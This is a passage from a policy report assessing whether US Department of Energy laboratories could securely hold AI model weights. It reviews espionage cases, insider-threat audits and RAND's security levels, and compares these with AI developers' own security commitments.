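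The subcommittee described several cases at DOE. In one, a program member reportedly downloaded more than 30,000 files from a national laboratory without permission just before returning to China. In another, a member used work done at a laboratory to file for an American patent in the name of a Chinese company. Neither case establishes that China obtained anything classified, and the number of files is a poor measure of harm, since a single file could hold all of a model's weights. The first case is the closest parallel to model theft, because a researcher with ordinary access reportedly copied a large amount of material and left the country with it.

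*Containment Breach*, a later investigation of DOE by the House Select Committee on China, reports that the FBI told the subcommittee that DOE faced the "most penetration attempts" of any US agency seeking to protect its technology. This describes attempts, and DOE's size and nuclear work would attract many of them even if its security were excellent.

### Turab Lookman

The best-known prosecution at a laboratory is that of Turab Lookman, who had worked at Los Alamos for at least 20 years. In May 2019 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that he had lied about his connection to the Thousand Talents program, first on an electronic form in 2017 and then to a laboratory counterintelligence official in 2018, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 05* reported.

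Lookman pleaded guilty in January 2020 to one charge of making a false statement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation* (2020), he had denied to the counterintelligence official that the program had recruited him or that he had applied to it. That September a court fined him $75,000 and sentenced him to five years of probation, during which he could not leave New Mexico. His conviction establishes that he concealed the recruitment, but not that he gave China anything.

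Prosecutors may have had little else to charge, because joining such a program had not been against DOE's rules. Paul Dabbar oversaw the laboratories as under secretary for science in the first Trump administration. He told the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee at its hearing *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) that on taking office he discovered that laboratory researchers could legally work for China at the same time. DOE's protection at that point consisted mostly of asking people about their foreign ties and relying on them to answer truthfully.

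### Strider's count of Los Alamos alumni

Strider sells security services, so it benefits when institutions worry about foreign recruitment. Its study followed up a 2017 article in the South China Morning Post, which reported, without giving a number, that so many former Los Alamos scientists were working on Chinese military research that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". Strider found at least 162 scientists who had worked at the laboratory and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 98 had been postdoctoral researchers, 49 visiting scholars and 15 permanent staff. At least one of the permanent staff had held a Q clearance, and at least 59 of the 162 joined Thousand Talents or its branch for younger scientists.

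Strider states that it alleges no illegal activity and does not hold the laboratory responsible. Its count of people who returned to China averages fewer than five a year. Because the count leaves out everyone who came from China and stayed in the United States, it can't be used to estimate how often a job at Los Alamos led to weapons work in China. Strider reports that 13 of the 15 permanent staff who returned joined talent programs. That share is less alarming than it sounds, because these programs exist partly to pay scientists who return, and Strider looked only at people who had returned.

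The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. Zhao Yusheng worked at Los Alamos for 18 years and received at least 28 government grants worth $19.8 million, some of them for sensitive research on warheads that penetrate deep into the ground. One of the postdoctoral researchers he sponsored returned to China, filed a national defence patent on similar technology, and is now affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Strider doesn't describe any stolen files in this case, and the researcher could have taken home everything that mattered as knowledge and experience.

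Politicians have since overstated Strider's finding. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China wrote that a Chinese outlet had celebrated the recruitment of more than 160 Los Alamos scientists "to support China's nuclear and weapons development". The number came from Strider, which had said that the scientists returned to support a variety of research programs, only some of them military.

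### "Containment Breach"

The committee made that claim in *Containment Breach*, its largest study of DOE, which it released with the House intelligence committee on 17 December 2025. Its staff found about 4,350 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged DOE funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. The papers were connected with more than 730 DOE awards and contracts. Using Chinese-language and other sources, the staff then identified which of those institutions belonged to what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. About 2,200 of the papers, roughly half, involved at least one of them.

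The second figure depends on how the committee defined that category, which includes the armed forces, state arms companies, laboratories that China has designated for defence work, and any university that China's defence-industry regulator helps to administer. The committee ranks seven universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", among the riskiest partners. Just over 150 of the 2,200 papers, or about 7%, involved them. The rest involved a wide range of institutions, and the count does not distinguish between a chemist at a listed university and an engineer at an arms company.

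Co-authorship is good evidence that two groups worked together on a particular subject. It can also reveal that an American scientist has a partner on a US restriction list, which the scientist's employer ought to know. But the paper is public, so its contents would have reached China anyway. Anything the partners taught each other while working together matters more, and a list of authors doesn't show that or whether the Chinese co-author did any military work.

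An acknowledgement is also weak evidence that DOE paid for the collaboration. Scientists thank the department when they use one of its X-ray sources, and many cite the contract under which a company or university runs an entire laboratory. The committee valued the awards and contracts at more than $6 billion, but it conceded that this includes laboratory operating contracts and noted that DOE had made many of the awards before June 2023. The sum therefore greatly overstates how much DOE spent on work with Chinese partners.

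One of the committee's examples shows the value and limits of the method. In 2025 researchers from Lawrence Berkeley and Brookhaven, two Office of Science laboratories, published a paper on a chemical reaction involving carbon dioxide with colleagues from three Chinese universities. One of the universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology, had been on a US export-restriction list since 2020 for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods for China's military. One of the paper's authors had been a postdoctoral researcher at Lawrence Berkeley from 2018 to 2021. The laboratories should have had to justify working with the institute. But the authorship does not show that the research helped the Chinese military, and someone who had worked at Lawrence Berkeley might well keep publishing with former colleagues.

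The committee's strongest cases rest on more than co-authorship. It reported that a professor at Stanford and the SLAC laboratory had simultaneously held a position with a subsidiary of the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics. It also obtained documents that it attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering. According to them, a 12-year partnership with another American professor led China to new materials for advanced weapons. Chinese institutions might exaggerate such claims to win credit at home, but a partnership they describe this way deserves an investigation.

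The report also criticized how DOE checks its partners. It found that DOE's research security office, set up only in 2023, lacked full access to the department's own award data, and that DOE did not check on grants after making them. The day after the report's release, Tilden, DOE's intelligence chief, told another House panel that the department did monitor projects continuously. Seven months later, in *Protecting American Innovation* (Ison, 2026), the chief of staff to DOE's under secretary for science told the select committee that DOE was now adding monitoring during projects and reviewing its whole approach to research security. The committee was therefore probably right that the earlier checks were limited.

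More seriously, the committee alleges that the head of DOE's counterintelligence office classified a report of significant security failures, some of which implicated that office. The committee called this burying the findings. According to its account, a federally funded research center had interviewed laboratory scientists and surveyed sites for the report, then sent it to DOE unclassified. DOE might have had a legitimate reason to keep the report from the public, since a list of weaknesses is useful to a spy, but a developer deciding whether to trust a laboratory with its weights would want to read it first.

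### What DOE has changed

DOE banned participation in talent programs in 2019, after Lookman's indictment and before the Senate report. The ban is in Order 486.1, which also restricts other work that foreign governments sponsor. Tilden testified that the order covers DOE employees and laboratory contractors. DOE now also requires annual certifications that university scientists on its grants don't belong to a malign program. Under these rules, membership itself violates DOE policy, so the department no longer has to catch someone lying about it. DOE still has to discover the membership, and a person willing to break the ban would probably also sign a false certificate.

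DOE also developed a science and technology risk matrix, which Tilden dates to 2018 and Ison to 2019. It sorts unclassified research in fields such as AI and quantum computing by risk, and the laboratories use it to decide what controls to place on foreign partners and visitors. DOE updated it in 2026. Ison testified to the committee that "unclassified does not always mean low risk". Neither official said where a company's model weights would fall in the matrix, but weights are the kind of material it is meant for, because they are sensitive without being classified.

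Congress made the most drastic change in its 2025 defence act, which closed the non-public areas of NNSA sites to citizens of China and three other countries. Ison reported in July 2026 that the three NNSA laboratories had revoked access for everyone the act covered except three people who received waivers. Geraldine Richmond, a former DOE under secretary, had warned beforehand that nearly 1,000 employees would lose their jobs and that America's adversaries might recruit some of them, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Ison did not say how many people had lost access, so it isn't clear whether her figure was right.

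The other 14 laboratories still admit many Chinese scientists, although DOE has tightened its checks. A 2026 letter from senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee gives DOE's figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. These categories may overlap, so their total would not be a count of people.

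Anna Puglisi, formerly the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, explained in *Examining Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (Puglisi, 2025) why DOE's checks on individual visitors may not be enough. China relies heavily on scientists, students and business people to collect technology, and they rarely appear in counterintelligence databases because they are not intelligence officers. DOE's new visitor questionnaire, introduced along with the NNSA restrictions, could reveal more about them if they answer honestly.

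### Should the laboratories exclude Chinese scientists altogether?

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to bar Chinese nationals from all 17 laboratories because they were worried about DOE's AI program, the Genesis Mission. They wrote in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) that DOE had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. They argued that DOE had too many applicants to vet, that China hides its scientists' affiliations, and that its government can compel even an innocent scientist to hand over what they have learned.

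The risk of compulsion is the strongest of these arguments because no background check can rule it out. Scientists with no ties to the Chinese state may still have parents in China through whom the state could pressure them. But the senators went well beyond that argument when they wrote that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". Strider's count, whatever its faults, shows some scientists taking jobs in China, which does not support a claim about all Chinese nationals.

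In August 2026 Cotton and Representative Pat Harrigan backed the GATE Act, a bill that would turn the request into law. The Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported that the bill would exclude citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, including those who already have access. The energy secretary could grant a waiver if the benefits outweighed the risks, and would have to tell Congress about each one within 30 days.

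Critics of a general ban point out that most of the documented collaboration was unclassified and that much of it was research the scientists meant to publish. That is a good reason not to call every joint paper a security breach. The lack of classification is less reassuring for sensitive work because, as Puglisi testified, China targets American research early, before the government has classified it or put it under export controls.

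The laboratories would also lose talent under a ban. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, told the 2025 hearing that international students earn 60% of American doctorates in computer science, and that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, both immigrants from enemy nations, had been essential to the Manhattan Project. Puglisi, who wants much tighter security, nevertheless thought that closing the doors would only benefit China. The House committee answered that the world has plenty of able researchers with no ties to foreign militaries. That may be true in physics, but it is less true in AI, where many of the leading researchers come from China. The laboratories would lose much less talent by excluding them from a single project than by excluding them from every laboratory.

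The third objection is that past enforcement singled out people of Chinese descent. *Testimony on "Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans"* (2019), submitted to the 2019 Senate investigation by the civil-rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC, accepted that the Chinese government sometimes steals technology but criticised the FBI for profiling and false prosecutions. According to APA Justice's *United States v. Lookman*, Lookman's case was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage. His guilty plea held up, but other cases failed. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer accused of hiding Chinese ties from DOE in a grant application, because they no longer believed they could prove the case. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative the following month.

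The House committee replies that Beijing itself targets people of Chinese heritage, while the United States goes after conduct. Beijing's targeting explains why Chinese recruiters approach those scientists, but it doesn't show that American investigators treated them fairly. The FBI agent who sought a warrant for Lee's home had reasoned much as the committee does. Puglisi testified that China exploits its diaspora and dismisses criticism as ethnic profiling, but that the United States must still protect the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity. Rules about conduct, such as the ban on undisclosed foreign contracts, are easier to defend on this ground than rules about nationality.

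### What this means for a copy of the weights

Most of these findings have little bearing on a copy of the weights held on a classified network at Los Alamos. Security clearances generally go only to American citizens, so foreign postdoctoral researchers and visiting scholars can't log in to such a network, and a nationality ban would add almost no protection. Joint papers with Chinese universities come from unclassified work.

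Lookman's case is relevant to a classified copy of the weights, since a cleared American can also take a foreign government's money and lie about it. Background investigations make such payments harder to hide than they were for an employee filling in a form in 2017, but the investigations still depend partly on what people disclose. Audits of how laboratories handle insider threats are therefore better evidence about the security of a classified copy than the number of Chinese visitors is.

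Talent programs are also better at transferring knowledge than files. Nobody can memorise trillions of weights, so a recruited scientist who wanted the model would have to copy it, as Lee copied his simulation codes, and a laboratory can guard against that. But scientists who had spent a year examining a closed model would remember a good deal about its architecture and training, and controls on copying would not stop them from using that knowledge in a new job abroad. The danger would be greater under S. 2938, which also covers training data and design details. A developer might therefore care as much about who studies its model, and where they work next, as about where the weights are stored.

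Nearly all the findings apply to a copy of the weights at an Office of Science laboratory. The researcher who left with 30,000 files had the kind of access these laboratories routinely give. Outside scientists use their shared facilities remotely, and the House committee complained that people tied to China's defence institutions had reached DOE's advanced computers through American collaborators. This doesn't prove that a visitor could access a restricted file, and these laboratories have closed areas for sensitive work. But a model on an ordinary shared supercomputer would be exposed to a large and changing group of users. DOE's 2019 ban on talent programs may not cover some of them, because they work for neither the department nor a laboratory.

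The GATE Act would remove some of those users and leave the rest with the same access. A laboratory could protect the weights better by putting them on a separate machine with a short list of named users and no remote login. It could then also keep its foreign chemists and physicists, who don't need access to the model.

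## How well do the laboratories protect classified computer files?

Clearances and isolated networks keep most outsiders away from files at a weapons laboratory, so the safety of the weights there would depend largely on how well the laboratory controls its own people. In the best-known incidents since 2000, Los Alamos lost control of portable storage or paper that its own workers handled, while hackers are known to have reached only unclassified systems. Federal auditors found that DOE's program against insider threats was incomplete more than eight years after it began. DOE has since rewritten the program's rules, but there is much less evidence about how well its sites follow them.

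### Four incidents

On 7 May 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards, were missing from a vault. The drives belonged to an emergency team that disables nuclear devices, and they held information that could help a hostile country develop a weapon. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for President Clinton and the energy secretary in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. They wrote that the rules gave staff eight hours to report such a loss, but the laboratory's director did not learn of it until 1 June.

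On 16 June investigators found the drives behind a photocopier, outside the vault but inside the secure area. They had already searched that room repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*, and one official suspected that someone had left the drives there out of fear. The FBI planned lie-detector tests for 28 people with unescorted access and 57 with escorted access, according to Route Fifty's *Disk drives found, but Los Alamos questions linger* (2000). Baker and Hamilton could not establish where the drives had been, so it is unclear whether anyone copied them.

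DOE ordered tighter security three days after the drives were found. Baker and Hamilton recommended encrypting such drives, giving them bar codes and logging each removal from the vault. They thought the existing rules were rigorous but staff had not followed them. They also thought the many offices that shared responsibility for security tended to treat it as somebody else's job. They wanted DOE to drop its "zero tolerance" policy, because employees who fear punishment may hide mistakes. Of these measures, encryption would matter most for model weights, because a thief could not use the files on a stolen drive without the key.

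In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and its director halted nearly all work at the laboratory. Investigators took months to conclude that the disks had never existed. Staff had entered bar codes in the inventory without attaching them to anything. Los Alamos then reduced its stock of removable media and kept more of what remained in central libraries.

In the 2006 case, Los Alamos National Laboratory lost control of classified documents. Police who had gone to a trailer home in Los Alamos on another matter found the documents there, some on paper and some on portable storage. An employee of a laboratory subcontractor had them, and her work had included helping to scan old records. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and prosecutors did not accuse her of passing the documents to anyone. The laboratory had left ports open on classified computers and blocked them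 afterwards, and the head of NNSA lost his job.

In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into systems at many organisations, including NNSA. DOE said the attack had affected very few of its systems, which it later restored, and there was no public sign that the hackers had reached classified information. CSIS notes that classified weapons systems run on air-gapped networks, which are harder to attack but not immune, while the unclassified research systems around them are less isolated.

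These cases suggest that isolation works fairly well against remote attackers and that portable storage is the weaker point. The 2006 case is the closest parallel to the theft of model weights, because someone with routine access to the room took files home and the laboratory found out by luck.

### The 2023 audit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined DOE's Insider Threat Program at the eight sites that develop and build nuclear weapons, including the three NNSA laboratories. DOE set up the program in 2014, after an Army intelligence analyst's leak led the president to require one at every agency that handles classified information. The program was meant to combine what the security, counterintelligence, personnel and cybersecurity offices each knew about a person. Nobody had done that in the case of Wen Ho Lee, when the staff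 who received computer alerts didn't know whom the FBI was investigating.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), DOE had still not met seven of the government's 26 minimum standards for insider threat programs. Since 2015, four outside or independent reviewers, including NASA and Carnegie Mellon University, had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but DOE was not formally tracking its responses. In 2021, NASA told DOE that 16 of the 18 risks and challenges it had identified six years earlier remained unresolved, and NASA ended its assistance early. DOE officials had told NASA's team that documentation was unnecessary because staff already knew what to do, and that more documentation could lead to more accountability.

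By 2019 DOE had completed 10 of the 55 tasks in its own plan for the program, and it then stopped tracking its progress. In 2021 a senior security official told staff to stop drafting the next plan.

Some of the unmet standards have little to do with theft. For instance, DOE had not formally trained the program's staff in privacy law, and it had not sent the energy secretary an annual report since the one for 2017. The gap in monitoring was more serious. The standards require software that records what each user does on every classified network, so that analysts can notice someone copying files they have no reason to copy. DOE's monitoring did not fully cover these networks, and DOE could not tell how large the gap was because it had not counted its stand-alone classified networks.

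A counterintelligence official estimated that closing the gap and covering all unclassified networks would cost $50 million for software and hardware and $5 million for 20 more analysts over five years. But the official in charge of the program had not pressed for the money, because it would have gone into another office's budget.

DOE had divided its insider threat program between two offices. The senior official responsible for the program worked in the security office, while the counterintelligence office ran the Analysis and Referral Center, which was supposed to collect warnings about individuals and refer them to the right investigators. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) reported that the senior official had no access to the center's referrals, no classified email account and no clearance to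 enter the intelligence offices. In March 2022, the Director of National Intelligence had warned the energy secretary that the split put DOE at greater risk.

The center also depended on working groups at each site, which at the weapons sites consisted mainly of contractors, but it did not consistently receive their information. The center's director told inspectors that this was partly because contractors feared losing their contracts. In four cases the center referred a concern to a site and never heard what the site did about it. GAO found that Sandia was the only one of the eight sites whose operating contract left out the order that established the program. Fear of losing a contract would also give a laboratory holding a company's weights a reason to keep quiet about a suspected theft, and the developer might learn of it late.

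GAO's audit shows that DOE was slow to build the program, though the older protections continued throughout. The audit did not test whether an insider could steal a file. DOE reported about 250 insider-related incidents in 2017, the latest year for which GAO had figures, and considered about 100 serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. DOE and its contractors employ more than 130,000 people, so there was roughly one reported incident for every 500 of them.

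### What DOE has fixed

In December 2024 DOE replaced the program's founding order with a much more detailed one, *Insider Threat Program* (2024). It gave sites 180 days to comply or submit a schedule for doing so. The table compares the seven unmet standards with the changes DOE has made since.

| Standard unmet in 2023 | Change since |
|---|---|
| Train all cleared staff every year | New order requires it |
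| Verify that they completed the training | New order requires training to meet national policy, which includes this check |
| Review the program's legal and policy compliance | New order requires reviews but lets the senior official decide how often |
| Monitor users on all classified networks | New order requires it, but sites monitor isolated networks themselves |
| Set procedures for obtaining sensitive records | New order requires them |
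| Train program staff in privacy and civil liberties | New order requires it |
| Report to the secretary every year | DOE resumed reports with the one for 2022 |

GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) counted the revised order among three priority recommendations that DOE had carried out since June 2024. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) highlighted three areas for the energy secretary, but not insider threats. By May 2026 GAO had closed five of the seven recommendations from its 2023 audit. DOE had only partly carried out the other two, which were to track reviewers' findings and to work out what resources the program needs.

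This is real progress, but GAO closed four of those five recommendations mainly because of what the new order requires, and DOE does not always follow its own orders. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) cites a recent inspection that found DOE had not consistently followed Order 486.1A, the current version of its rules on foreign talent-recruitment programs. As of March 2026, GAO was still waiting to see whether DOE would provide more resources to help the program meet the minimum standards.

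DOE has also ended the split between the two offices. In September 2025 it approved moving the whole program to the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, and an order from the Department of Energy (2026) names that office's director as the senior official. One person can now see the referrals and direct the program. But the Director of National Intelligence had recommended a stand-alone program, arguing that an effective one should not be subordinate to either security or counterintelligence. Counterintelligence officers usually want to keep an investigation secret, which can conflict with quickly warning a site to cut off someone's access.

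The new rules on monitoring matter most for model weights. The center monitors classified systems connected to DOE's wider network. For an isolated system, it approves the site's monitoring software and receives the site's findings. A developer that insisted on an isolated machine would therefore be better protected from hackers but would rely more on the laboratory's contractor to monitor the contractor's own staff. DOE has not published the number of its stand-alone classified networks, so it is hard to judge how well this arrangement covers them.

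### Secure rooms and unclassified networks

In 2022 the Department of Energy's inspector general received an anonymous complaint about the SCIFs, or secure rooms, at the department's Washington headquarters. The inspector general's *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy's Office of Intelligence* (2024) confirmed that some did not meet intelligence-community requirements. The counterintelligence office had not renewed expired temporary approvals for about 43% of the rooms it occupied there, and some had been expired since March 2020. About 43% of its rooms had not had the required technical security reviews, and about 57% had gone without annual self-assessments for several years.

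These percentages are all multiples of one-seventh, so the inspectors may have looked at only seven rooms. They reported missed checks but no theft of information. Missed checks can leave a room's weaknesses undiscovered, but they do not prove that it has any.

More worryingly, DOE's own assessors had criticised the office's handling of secure rooms in 2008, 2013 and 2018, and the office had never written a formal plan to fix what they found. Officials blamed a staff shortage, with only a few people overseeing more than 90 secure rooms across the department. Some are at the laboratories, although the inspection did not examine those rooms. The office had begun catching up in 2023 and promised to finish its corrections by the end of 2025. The same office now runs the Insider Threat Program.

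The DOE Office of Inspector General issued 33 cybersecurity findings on unclassified networks for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. According to its report on management challenges, part of the reason is that contractors at some sites were still working to outdated security requirements, often because nobody had funded the new ones, and some sites took direction from their local DOE office but not from the department's chief information officer. DOE also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025. These weaknesses would matter a great deal for weights kept on an ordinary research system at an Office of Science laboratory. They matter less for a classified machine, though an attacker could use unclassified systems to learn who administers it.

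### What the laboratories do well

The laboratories have protections that few companies could match. Clearance investigators can examine a person's finances and foreign contacts more deeply than most employers can. The Human Reliability Program also continuously evaluates people with access to nuclear explosives and certain materials for drug use, mental illness and signs of poor judgment. Where staff handle a nuclear explosive, two authorised people must keep each other or the item in view. On-site armed guards respond to any incident, and the classified networks are air-gapped.

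The laboratories have also kept weapon designs for about 80 years. Baker and Hamilton, reviewing an embarrassing failure, concluded that managers and scientists had on the whole handled the tension between science and secrecy well for decades. This is a strong argument for the laboratories, though the W-88 case shows that at least some design information reached China. A developer could not easily recreate a culture in which thousands of people have handled secrets throughout their careers.

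However, the strictest of these measures protect physical objects. A guard can stop someone carrying out plutonium because it sets off detectors, but a drive holding a model looks like any other drive. The two-person rule covers nuclear explosives, but a system administrator can usually copy a file alone. A laboratory could extend the rule to anyone who can read the raw weights. This would probably be easier for a laboratory than for a company, because laboratory staff already accept such restrictions. In 2000, Baker and Hamilton recommended considering two-person rules for classified media.

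### What the public record leaves out

Most of the known failures come from an institution that outsiders constantly inspect. The Rudman panel counted about 115 investigations and reports on DOE security between 1979 and 1999. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 27 audits and inspections, on all subjects, in six months. No inspector general publishes reports on private AI companies. The public record also leaves out successes, because nobody writes a report when a laboratory keeps a file safe for 30 years.

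Counting known failures would therefore make the laboratories look worse than less scrutinised organisations. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory discovers and discloses half of its lapses and a company one in 20. If the public knows of ten lapses at the laboratory and two at the company, the laboratory has had 20 and the company 40.

The record also leaves out failures that would make the laboratories look worse. Los Alamos took more than five years to discover Lee's copying, and an undetected theft would not appear in any audit. The government also withholds some of what auditors find. The DOE Office of Inspector General published only a short summary of *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026) because the full audit contained controlled information. The national task force's detailed assessments of the Insider Threat Program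 are classified.

Repeated findings are better evidence of how well the laboratories protect their files than the number of incidents is. Close inspection explains why the public knows that DOE's secure rooms missed their reviews, but it doesn't explain why assessors had to raise similar problems for more than a decade. An institution inspected that closely ought to correct its faults faster than others do, so DOE's slowness is a fair criticism.

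Test attacks on the classified networks would provide even fairer evidence, because the testers would record failed attempts as well as successful ones. The government would almost certainly classify the results, so a developer would need cleared staff to read them.

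## How well do the developers protect the same weights?

A developer deciding whether to trust a laboratory with its weights would compare the laboratory's security with that of the computers that hold the weights now. Those computers belong to the developer or to a cloud company, and many serve customers over the internet. Little is public about their security, and the most direct estimate is one specialist's opinion from May 2025.

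### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND sorted attackers into five groups by skill, money and existing access, and matched each group with a security level. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real targets. It then asked about 30 experts which groups could carry out each one. RAND assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the technique it blocks.

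| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers attacking at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets people use the weights but resists copying, approval by several people, an insider threat program |
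| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of the weights even while the model runs |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

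The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. The scale is useful for comparing institutions, but a company with every SL4 measure in place could not be sure of keeping out the attackers the table lists for SL4.

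Some of these measures, such as the limit on outgoing data, would restrict a commercial service more than a laboratory. If a machine holding a closed model of 1.56 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3, could send out only 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about six months to extract the file, by which time a comparable open-weight model would probably exist. Under the same limit, the model could produce roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second. That would serve several hundred people at once, which might be enough for a weapons laboratory but not for a company with millions of users.

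An output limit of 100 kilobytes per second would work less well for researchers who had to take a model's activations out of the machine. If one layer's activations for a single token filled 20 kilobytes, only five tokens' worth could leave each second, so the researchers would have to analyse them on the machine. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits too, and some called them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

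### A draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later published a proposal from the RAND team that similarly found that no existing facility, government or commercial, could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The proposal would have the Department of Defense or DOE start with small prototypes and then build secure AI data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships modelled on the national laboratories would run them. DOE would therefore be building new facilities rather than using the rooms it has.

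The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and officials, has begun to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its acknowledged contributors include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though this does not imply that either endorses the whole document.

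The draft would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated areas inside a network cut off from the internet. Anyone training a model, running it or studying its internals would have to work inside an enclave and use only code that others had tested and digitally signed. A physical limit on the connection's speed would stop the weights from leaving quickly even if every other defence failed. Staff would move larger files between sites on encrypted drives. The buildings would follow some of the rules for SCIFs, the government's secure rooms, and nobody would be alone with the equipment.

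Staff at Los Alamos would find much of this familiar. The draft's weakest part is vetting, where the government has powers that companies lack. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier system of checks and interviews as the closest private firms can feasibly come to government clearances, but they leave open whether it would be good enough. A laboratory would already have the clearances but would still have to build the enclave.

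The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to, though it does not expect them to adopt it now. That means starting early on buildings and chips, because chip makers need years to add security features. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of their protection. They also note that commercial designs don't try to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the machine, so for now a developer has to trust anyone who can open the server.

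### What the developers promise

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed its security measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. They include limits on outgoing data, control over the software on staff computers and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. The company's earlier plans also described granting only temporary access to weights and planting fake weights to trap intruders.

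In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers it promises its standard would stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic may still try to stop these people, such as employees recruited by a foreign government, whom DOE's clearances and its ban on talent-recruitment programs are meant to catch.

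Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. But the company won't commit to meeting that level alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a reasonable worry about pausing development, but a weaker reason for leaving weights less protected, unless the protection itself slows researchers down a great deal.

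Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small trial meant to measure how much productivity would be lost by working on isolated networks. In May 2026 the company postponed the trial's first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on other security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and tested some of its work in them, but it had not focused on the physical security they would need. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon, as Los Alamos already does with one model.

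Anthropic's main security goal is to make most of a list of improvements by July 2027. Much of the detail is secret, and the company calls such targets public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic (2026) thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but if the security improvements take until July, it could have a model that calls for SL4 under its own recommendations before it has finished hardening its systems.

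The other two leading American developers have made weaker security commitments. In 2025, IFP reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. RAND's definition of SL2 doesn't cover insiders or criminal syndicates. DeepMind recommended higher levels for models that could automate AI research. IFP also reported that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. This was a little harsh, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required a "High" standard of security for such models, though it left OpenAI to judge whether it had met that standard. Either company may have tightened its rules since.

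Developers' actual security can also differ from what they have promised. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and had talked with the companies, but this was a personal estimate and is now 18 months old. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

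### Companies that already host the models

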